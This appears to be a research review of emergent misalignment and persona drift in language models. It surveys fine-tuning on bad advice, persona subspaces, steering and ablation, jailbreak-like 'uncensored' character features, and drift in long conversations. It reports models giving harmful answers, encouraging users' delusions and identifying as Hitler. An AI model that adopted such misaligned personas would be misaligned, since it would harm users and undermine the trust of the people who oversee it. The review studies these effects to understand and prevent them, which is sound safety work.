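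The similarity may extend to the parts of the network that produce the change. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained respectively on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed activations towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

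They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output. Misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine questions. The answers used to find the heads all came from the medical version, which may have made the three versions look more alike than they are.

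In both studies, every version started from the same checkpoint and was fine-tuned on advice in much the same format. Both studies also extracted their directions from models that were already misaligned, so they couldn't show directly that the structure existed before fine-tuning.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf extracted a set of directions from the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt, then read it under two other prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The answer was identical in both readings, so the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The usual method for persona vectors compares replies with different content, so the content can also affect the difference.

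Nadaf did this for code, medicine, finance and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each domain. Each set of four spans a subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. To compare two such subspaces, one can pair up their directions and average the squared cosines of the angles between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Random subspaces have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The four domains had a mean overlap of 0.513, which corresponds to angles of about 45 degrees. All six pairs were between 0.479 and 0.545.

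The observed overlap is 657 times the random value, but random subspaces are a very weak baseline. We would expect some overlap because all four extractions contrasted a reckless speaker with a cautious one. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. A better test is to compare the persona subspace with the writing-style subspace. The two are mostly distinct, since the parts of each that the domains share had an overlap of only 0.182.

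Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad data while projecting the persona subspace out of its activations. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers, persona subspace | Misaligned answers, random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning (27.7% if nothing is removed) | 0.0% | 27.5% |
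| Added to the original model | up to 45.4% | none |

The random subspace for removal had the same number of dimensions, and the random vector for injection had the same length. As the injected dose increased, misalignment rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. At the highest of these doses, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one.

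*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that the persona framework may be "more high level and correlational than mechanistic". These experiments partly answer that objection, because in this model, at least, the subspace does more than correlate with misalignment. But misalignment doesn't depend on the subspace alone. When Nadaf removed it from a model after harmful fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only about a third. The subspace seems to matter more during fine-tuning than afterwards.

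### What the removal experiment leaves open

The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and Nadaf's measure of it fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This measure comes from the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that makes all the answers well behaved will reduce it to zero.

It is therefore unclear what the subspace contains. Removing it might prevent only misalignment, or it might leave the model unable to represent any bad character, including a villain in a story. Nadaf had a test of whether a model can portray a bad character on request but did not run it on this model. If the model lost that ability, removing the subspace would be much less useful as a safety measure, because a good assistant sometimes has to write villains.

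The random control is also imperfect, because it matches the subspace's number of dimensions but not how much of the model's normal activity lies in them. Removing a more active part of the residual stream could do more damage, whatever that part represents. Nadaf did rule out the possibility that the subspace is just the Assistant Axis. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.565, but removing only the part of the subspace orthogonal to the axis still reduced misalignment to 0.0%.

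A larger concern is that Nadaf did not reproduce the main emergent misalignment result, that fine-tuning on insecure code produces more misaligned answers than fine-tuning on the same code presented as teaching material. In Nadaf's runs, models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version. The expected difference appeared only in the training signal, where the first step on the unexplained insecure code pushed the model about 7% harder towards misaligned answers.

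All of this comes from one 14-billion-parameter model. That model had already been post-trained, so the extraction can't show whether pre-training or post-training created the subspace. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early trait vectors make it plausible that pre-training did, but those vectors came from other models.

### A valley in the weights

Nadaf also measured loss curvature, which is easy to confuse with evidence for basins. Loss is the quantity that training tries to minimise, and researchers often picture a trained model as sitting at the bottom of a valley. Nadaf moved the model's weights a small distance *x* along the directions that harmful fine-tuning changes and measured how quickly a loss rose:

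increase in loss ∝ *x*^*p*

If *p* is 2, the valley has a rounded floor, and doubling the distance quadruples the increase. A larger *p* means a flatter floor, along which a model could drift towards misalignment with almost no increase. Nadaf found a *p* of 2.001 for the persona directions and 2.002 for random ones. The method recovered the correct value of 4.00 from an artificial flat valley, so it would have detected a flat floor. The persona directions were also about seven times as steep in total as the random ones.

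So the model has no flat path toward the harmful persona. But this valley is in weight space, and it surrounds the original model. The measurement doesn't show a second valley around the misaligned model, and it isn't direct evidence of whether activations return to a particular region while a model is talking. Nadaf also took these directions from the weight changes in models that were already misaligned, and never measured how closely the directions match the activation subspace.

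### The training method matters

A model can contain a harmful persona direction that fine-tuning does not use. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning.

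One proposed explanation is that low-capacity fine-tuning on bad code makes a model generally malicious because that is an easy way to produce such code. With more capacity, as in full fine-tuning, the model can learn to write bad code without becoming malicious in general. Whether this holds depends on the data, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt also moved the direction from one model into another that shared only its pre-training. This produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that the direction isn't specific to a single post-trained checkpoint.

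Their most surprising result was that steering a model *away* from the harmful persona during full fine-tuning on the medical advice increased misalignment. It rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion one, while steering along random directions caused no increase. Nadaf, by contrast, had eliminated misalignment by projecting out a persona subspace during training. The results may differ because steering pushes activations past zero, which training then compensates for, whereas projection sets that component to zero. Keeping a model away from a harmful direction is therefore not a generally reliable defence.

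### One evil persona or several

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind, which suggests that harmful datasets don't all lead to the same character.

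Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar variety in four open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B). They repeated Wang and colleagues' search for features that become more active after harmful fine-tuning. They chose 126 features from those whose activity rose most, selecting ones whose descriptions suggested things like jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, and steered the models with each.

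Only 20% of these features induced misalignment. The most effective one in Gemma 3 represents an "uncensored" jailbreak character and produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% with fine-tuning. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features led to three different kinds of answer to the same question. One made the model declare that everyone should worship it, another made it say how men and women should behave, and the third produced rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

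The 20% figure is weaker evidence against a single persona than it might seem. Random features almost never caused misalignment, so 20% is a high rate by comparison. A sparse autoencoder can also split one concept into several features, so features for separate traits, such as vanity and prejudice, could belong to one persona. The distinct answers in Gemma 2 are better evidence for several harmful personas, but they come from steering one feature at a time. A fine-tuned model activates many features together and might combine them into one persona.

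Vetter and colleagues also found that strengthening the assistant persona can reduce misalignment as well as weakening the harmful one does. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, boosting a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. Part of the apparent shift toward a harmful persona may therefore be a loss of the usual assistant persona.

### Damage to the whole cast

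Harmful fine-tuning might also damage a model's overall ability to play characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) call this persona-model collapse and distinguish it from a change in which character the Assistant resembles. They studied GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B, all much larger than the models in most activation research.

Each model played 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flowers, and answered a 30-item questionnaire about morality as each of them. It answered every item ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. The characters had become cruder, but much of the change also occurred with harmless training.

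Fine-tuning also made the answers less consistent. A measure of how closely repeated answers agreed fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. In GPT-4o, some repeated answers jumped from one end of the scale to the other. They differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after training on insecure code, but in only two cases after training on secure code. Two competing characters might cause these jumps, but so could a less stable representation of one character.

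Costa and Vicente then looked at activations in Qwen3-235B as it read descriptions of 1,000 personas. They estimated how many dimensions the differences between personas effectively occupied, using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, then:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Two equal variances give a ratio of 2. Variances of 4 and 1, as in the earlier example of four roles, give 25/17, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one line. Shifting every persona towards evil by the same amount would leave the ratio unchanged.

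At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure training than in the original model, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the drop was only half a point larger, and each kind of training was run only once. The evidence for collapse inside the network is therefore much weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

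The questionnaires also show that misaligned models don't simply act like a toxic character. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when Costa and Vicente told them to play such a character, but most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly every moral concern highly.

### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the behaviour of a model fine-tuned on harmful data depends strongly on how much the question resembles that data. A model that had switched to an evil persona might be expected to behave badly whatever the question. They fine-tuned six models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on various harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 real user prompts.

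For each prompt, they measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between its activation in the original model and the average activation of the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They calculated this correlation from groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, so the relationship for individual prompts must be weaker.

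The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% with the content unchanged. Format may explain why Soligo and colleagues' directions were so similar. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

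In the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing the direction from that training cut misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction from insecure-code training raised it to 15.28%. Nadaf's subspaces for code and medicine overlapped, though in a different model and before any fine-tuning. A model may represent a reckless programmer and a reckless doctor in similar ways even if fine-tuning on bad code and on bad medical advice changes it in different ways.

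Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting an evil persona. Part of their argument is that models *prompted* to be evil show almost no relationship with distance, since the correlation averages −0.08 across four models. But the correlation differed widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma 3 27B and −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as Olmo's correlation after harmful fine-tuning.

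Their main result still rules out a crude version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a harmful persona on every prompt, but it is compatible with a harmful persona that some prompts evoke more readily than others. The persona selection model allows for this, since the content of a conversation can affect which version of the Assistant appears.

### Cycles of misalignment and realignment

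Misaligned models can recover quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This quick recovery might suggest that the assistant persona is a basin with a strong pull.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on alternating batches of bad and good financial advice. One sequence ran bad, good, bad, and the other ran good, bad, good. In the initial results, about 40 good examples were enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned through another round of bad advice.

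The model's apparent immunity to a second round of bad advice was an artefact of answer length. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, a second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. It is not clear why length matters so much. In the corrected results, the model's behaviour follows its most recent training.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights, which earlier researchers had reported at the onset of misalignment. They saw one spike, around step 200, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in later phases. The lack of a matching turn is only weak evidence against a boundary between personas, because a model could cross one without any sharp turn in its weights.

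Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggested. Nadaf replies that the length problem affects only the safe answers they generated themselves, not the datasets used to demonstrate emergent misalignment. That seems right, since Rao and colleagues also saw misalignment after training on bad advice. Their study mainly undermines claims about how the model recovers.

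Even a fast recovery would be poor evidence for an assistant basin, because training on good examples would restore the assistant persona whether or not a basin existed.

### What a shared direction proves

Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on harmful advice in a similar format change in similar ways. The transfers between Soligo and colleagues' models show that this shared change helps cause the misalignment. Nadaf's experiments make it likely that fine-tuning uses structure the model already has. Li and colleagues' results show that the similarity doesn't extend to every kind of harmful data.

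But two datasets can shift a model's activations in the same direction without moving them to the same place. Suppose one dataset moves a model's average activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and another moves it from (0, 0) to (4, 0). The two changes have a cosine similarity of 1. If a harmful persona occupied a small region around (4, 0), only the second model would be in it. The cosine similarity would still be 1 if no such region existed.

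Models can shift in the same direction without a basin, a little like marbles released from one spot on a tilted table, which all roll the same way even with no cup at the other end. Training tends to make whatever changes reduce the loss most easily, so models that share a starting point and have similar data will often change in the same way.

Nadaf's injection results also show no obvious boundary. Misalignment kept rising with the dose until many answers became incoherent. But because the results are averaged over many prompts, the smooth rise could hide abrupt changes in individual answers.

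A fine-tuned model stays misaligned after training ends, but this is weak evidence for a basin because training has changed the network itself. The lasting values in Minder and colleagues' models are weak evidence for the same reason.

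## Drift away from the assistant in long conversations

Unlike fine-tuning, a conversation does not change a model's parameters, so a return to the assistant persona is easier to interpret. If that persona is a basin, a model that has drifted away from it should return once the conversation stops pushing it away, and researchers can check for this turn by turn.

### Instructions that fade

Early researchers tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompts. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had a short program score the new answer from 0 to 1, for example by detecting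 its language.

On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went by. It also began to follow the other chatbot's prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from its partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted from its instructions too.

Li and colleagues suspect that attention causes the drift. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among all the earlier tokens, so a longer conversation can leave less for the system prompt. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's share stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a message, then dropped sharply by its next turn. If dilution were the only cause, the share would have fallen with every new token. Boosting attention to the prompt made the chatbots follow it for longer. This supports the explanation, but the researchers still call it a hypothesis.

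*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research in which models gradually stopped following constraints that users had set and went back to their default ways of responding. For example, a model that stops speaking French after a user has asked for it is still in the assistant persona, and may well have moved closer to it. To study drift away from the default itself, researchers need a model that hasn't been assigned another character.

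### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues ran conversations of this kind with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without a system prompt. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The conversations covered four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical talk about AI and self-awareness. For each area, the researchers wrote five user characters with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns.

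They averaged the activations at each turn across conversations and projected the result onto the Assistant Axis. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the models moved much further towards the role-playing end of the axis. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

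In one conversation where Qwen drifted, the user believed they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept insisting that something more than pattern matching was happening, and the projection fell. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen told them they were "touching the edges of something real". Lu and colleagues then replayed the same user messages with activation capping, and Qwen hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

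The average curves are less informative about basins. They could change smoothly even if each conversation jumped abruptly from one basin to another, because the jumps could happen at different turns. Steering results averaged over many prompts have the same limitation.

The later averages also include only the conversations that lasted that long. If conversations that stay close to the assistant tend to finish early, the average will fall even if no single conversation drifts. Plotting each conversation separately would deal with both problems.

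### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues also converted about 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. They then used regression to predict the projection of the model's next reply onto the axis from the embedding of the user's message.

The embeddings explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the models near the assistant. Readings were low after users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested writing in a particular voice or disclosed emotional distress.

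Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message "rather than where it was before", but their regression can't support this comparison because the model's previous position was not one of the predictors. If correct, the conclusion would be a serious problem for the idea of basins, because a model in a basin should tend to stay there.

The latest message also carries information about that previous position. A user who has confided in a model for ten turns will probably do so again in the eleventh, when the model has already drifted. Some of the 53% to 77% may simply reflect the difference between conversations about code and those about grief.

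A toy formula shows how a model with a strong memory could produce similar results:

position now = *b* × (previous position) + (1 − *b*) × (pull of the latest message)

Suppose the pull is 10 for a coding message and 2 for a confiding one, and *b* is 0.8, so that four fifths of each position comes from the one before. A conversation that starts at 10 and consists of confiding messages moves to 8.4, then 7.1, then 6.1, and eventually settles near 2. A coding conversation stays at 10. Once both have settled, the latest message predicts the position perfectly, but it doesn't predict the change since the previous turn, because there is no change. If *b* were 0, earlier positions would have no effect, but the latest message would predict the current position just as well.

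A better experiment would be to send the same message to a model after different conversations and compare the replies. Even if the replies differed, the model might not have basins. In the toy formula with *b* at 0.8, a long run of confiding messages leads to the same resting point wherever the model started. With separate basins, the same run could lead to two or more resting points, depending on where the model started.

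### Position and later harm

Drift is a safety problem if models far from the assistant are more willing to do harm. To test this, Lu and colleagues used role prompts to place models at many points along the axis. They combined 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening exchanges, and measured the projection of each reply onto the axis. They then followed each exchange with each of 440 harmful questions, each in a separate continuation.

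The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Models near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers.

Much of the remaining variation depends on the role. The demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, although the two are about equally far from the assistant.

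The correlation in this experiment is weaker evidence about drift than it appears, because the role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived and could have caused both the low reading and the harmful answer. A model that has drifted to the same position without a role prompt may be more or less dangerous. In the case studies, drifted models encouraged delusions and social isolation, but the researchers chose those conversations to illustrate the problem, so we can't infer from them how common it is.

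### What carries a persona across the user's turn

In the first of Beckmann and Butlin's two small experiments with Qwen 3 32B, the reading on the Assistant Axis during the user's messages barely depended on which persona was writing the replies. The model must therefore recover the persona when it starts its next reply, and Beckmann and Butlin suggest that it does so from the key-value cache.

For every token, each attention head computes two more lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the information to be passed on. The model stores both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. At a later token, the head computes a third list, the query, and compares it with all the stored keys. It then adds up the stored values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query best. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, it can draw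 on 64,000 stored key-value pairs (8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens).

In their second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin loaded the conversation that had turned Qwen into a "ghost in the machine". They shifted the stored keys and values for the model's earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis at layers 32 to 47, but left the text of the conversation unchanged. When they then asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a language model every time.

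The model also answered 12 other questions about its experience, AI morality and safety, ten times each. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (the assistant) to 9 (the character that claims to be conscious). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

So the character of Qwen's reply depended on how the model had represented its own earlier replies, as well as on the user's latest message. This is evidence against the idea that a model's position doesn't depend on its earlier states. But it comes from a single conversation, and editing the cache is a kind of steering. The experiment shows that stored activations can change the persona, but it doesn't measure how much they do so in ordinary use.

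The transcript determines what is in the cache, unless someone edits the activations. Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another server, operators usually rebuild the cache by running the transcript through the model again, which gives almost the same numbers. So if a ghostly persona persists in an ordinary chat, this is because the model keeps processing the ghostly things it has already written.

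### Prompted personas that mostly hold

If the default assistant exerted a strong pull, a model playing someone else should gradually slip back into it. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire in character, and three judge models rated its symptoms from the conversation. Both scores ran from 0 to 36.

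| Level of symptoms in the prompt | Change in self-report, turns 6 to 18 | Change in observers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| High | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Low | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The models kept describing themselves as the prompt specified, but they showed fewer of the stronger symptoms as the conversation went on. The questionnaire may hide drift because its questions remind the model of its assigned character.

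The falling ratings could reflect a pull back towards the default, but only a weak one. In a separate test, each model wrote one account of a working day, and observers rated the high-symptom character at 20 and the default model at about 2. The fall of 3.5 points is only about a fifth of that difference.

The topic of conversation may explain even this much drift. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with five models, compared free conversations about a school day with scripted ones. The script kept returning to lectures, group work and homework, where attention problems were likely to show. The ratings fell again in the free conversations, but the script reduced the drift by up to 97%. Evidently the models could still play the character and had just had fewer occasions to show it. Each scripted question may also have brought back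 a persona that had begun to fade.

Some drift comes from confusion about who said what. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus to simulate conversations between a client with an assigned persona and a responder. They asked the client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before the conversation and at intervals during it. They measured drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the client's earlier and later answers.

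Luo and Laban then labelled every message in the transcript as coming from the model itself or from its partner. This reduced drift in all three models and eliminated "echoing", in which one model starts to mirror the other. Similar confusion about who said what might explain why LLaMA2-chat-70B took on its partner's instructions. Echoing also complicates studies of conversations between models, such as *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), because two models that end up sounding alike may only be copying each other.

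### Coding sessions and frontier models

Lu and colleagues could measure activations only in models with public parameters, and none of their three models was at the frontier. For the strongest models, outside researchers have to rely on behaviour. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real sessions to study behaviour. In these sessions, people had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, mostly for programming. The main session had 9,643 steps.

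At chosen points, they copied the conversation so far, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and then discarded it. This kept the questions from affecting the rest of the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the default assistant. They compared it with the answer to the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length:

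drift gap = (score after filler) − (score after the real session)

In the main session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for GPT-5. Llama 3.3 70B, which had drifted in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, had a gap close to zero. In tests added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models don't consistently drift less.

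The gap usually appeared early rather than building up over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 and reached 0.68 by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, which the researchers tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffling the session or substituting an unrelated one made little difference. This looks more like an immediate reaction to a certain kind of text than a gradual drift away from the assistant.

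A large gap also doesn't mean that the model has left the assistant persona. In a typical drifted answer, the model names Python as a favourite language instead of saying, as it would by default, that it has no preferences. On questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", the average gap among six models that drifted was only 0.09. Ding and colleagues say that they measure the manner of a reply, not a hidden persona. This may be why coding produced drift in their study but kept Lu and colleagues' models near the assistant.

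The choice of judge model also affects the size of the gap and whether any drift appears at all. When five judges scored the same answers, the average gap across the sessions ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, though the same models drifted most under each judge. In the comparison of 23 models, most were continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so some of the change may be imitation of Claude's style.

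Ding and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant Axis could explain the change in manner. After part of a coding session, they steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant at layer 32. Stronger steering restored the projection, but the judge's scores did not recover and, if anything, fell. Steering one layer may have been too weak, since Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. Still, a model's manner can evidently stay changed while its projection on the axis returns to normal.

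The meaning of a direction may shift during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end. The changes mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, and steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points. Researchers extracted the Assistant Axis from answers to single questions, so they should check whether it still separates the assistant from other characters after fifteen turns of emotional conversation.

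### Coming back after drift

The clearest recorded return to the assistant comes from one of Lu and colleagues' case studies. The user first told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who deals in inside information, and the projection dropped as Qwen began to answer unethical requests. The projection dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background, and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After enough explanations, it returned to the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests, but refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

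Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of "an Assistant attractor". But practical questions raise the projection in any conversation, so the user was pushing Qwen towards the assistant. A test for a basin would have to stop pushing the model away from the assistant without pushing it back. This is hard to do in a conversation because every user message has some effect.

Ding and colleagues came closer to testing a neutral message. They first showed that scores returned close to the maximum after a short reminder that the model was an AI without preferences, with an example of a terse answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect lasted for at least 20 further turns. The effect isn't surprising, since the reminder is more or less an instruction on how to answer the test questions. As a control, they inserted an exchange with the same structure about converting units. In Claude Sonnet 5, this recovered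 about a third as much as the reminder.

Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks keep models near the assistant, and unit conversion is a bounded task. The control's result might therefore come from the task itself, rather than from the model drifting back on its own when something interrupts the session.

Recovery under continued pressure would be better evidence of a pull. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) analyses conversations in which people spent up to two hours trying to make a model misbehave. Periods of misaligned behaviour lasted about two turns on average, and after recovering, the model typically behaved well for three or four turns while the attack continued. These figures come from conversations in which the model recovered, so they don't measure how often it fails to recover. A model might also recover because the attacker's next request was more blatant and easier to refuse.

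A model can also appear to recover without doing so. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that normally spoke as "Paul" on the chat service Discord. The persona lost its privileged place in the agent's set-up, but the agent still had access to the earlier conversation. After an ordinary greeting, the agent treated Paul as someone else and denied that it could talk to the user on Discord. When the user contradicted it, it went back to speaking as Paul. The paper treats speaking as Paul again and recovering the persona as separate things to test. An assistant that starts sounding normal again may likewise not have recovered.

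Other experiments show how strongly a persona can depend on the latest message. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*) gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as first-person questions and answers. With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. As they added more, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The switch follows the same S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues found, and such a curve can occur without a boundary between basins.

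Berczi and colleagues then mixed the biographical answers with ordinary answers from an AI and put tags around the biographical ones. If the next question had tags, the model answered as Hitler. If it didn't, the model stayed closer to the assistant, although the preceding conversation was the same. When the researchers tagged the AI's answers instead, the pattern reversed. The conversation had made two characters available, and whether the latest question had tags determined which one the model adopted. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a conversation settles into one basin and stays there.

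Beckmann and Butlin nevertheless cite this work as evidence that a model is difficult to steer back once a conversation has moved it into an evil persona. The recovery figures come from a different experiment, in which Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then showed it normal AI answers. Those answers restored 68% of its lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. This shows that more training makes a persona harder to reverse, but not that a conversation can make one harder to reverse. Berczi and colleagues consider the personas they induced by conversation alone to be largely role-play.

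## What separate basins would require, and the case for them

A model that drifts away from the assistant persona and then returns may have only one place to settle, so a return is not enough to show that personas occupy separate basins. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated creatures in a program called Lenia, gives the usual definition of a basin. An attractor is a state, or a family of states, where a system settles, and its basin is the set of all states from which the system ends up there. If personas have separate basins, four things should be true:

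- Conversations that start in different states converge on the same persona.
- After a small push away from the persona, the model goes back without help.
- A barrier separates the persona from the next one, so a large enough push moves the model into another persona, where it stays after the push ends.
- The route matters. Under the same conditions, the model can be in either of two personas, depending on where it was before. This is called hysteresis.

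Any stable resting point produces convergence and recovery, even if it is the only one. A barrier and hysteresis require at least two.

A basin also differs from a cluster, which is a group of points that lie close together. In a basin, points move towards a common state. Points can lie close together without others nearby moving towards them, so Lu and colleagues' role map could contain tight groups of roles without containing any basins.

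*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* uses the phrase "attractor-like basins" for regions where a model's conversations with itself repeatedly end up. This repetition is evidence of convergence, but testing for recovery means pushing a conversation out of the region and seeing whether it returns. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) therefore treats a model's response to inserted text as separate evidence from how densely its states cluster.

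The creatures in the Lenia study can travel and turn freely without leaving their attractor, so an assistant basin could allow a wide range of tones. According to the study, one type of disturbance tests only one slice of a basin, so a persona that recovers from flattery might not recover from an argument about consciousness.

### Toy systems with two resting points, one and none

Suppose a single number *x* describes a model's character at each turn, with −1 for the assistant and 1 for some other persona. The user's push is *u*, and the next state is:

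*x*(*t*+1) = *x* + 0.5(*x* − *x*³) + *u*

With no push, a conversation that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.30, 0.43 and 0.61, and settles at 1. One that starts at −0.2 settles at −1, because the barrier between the two basins is at 0.

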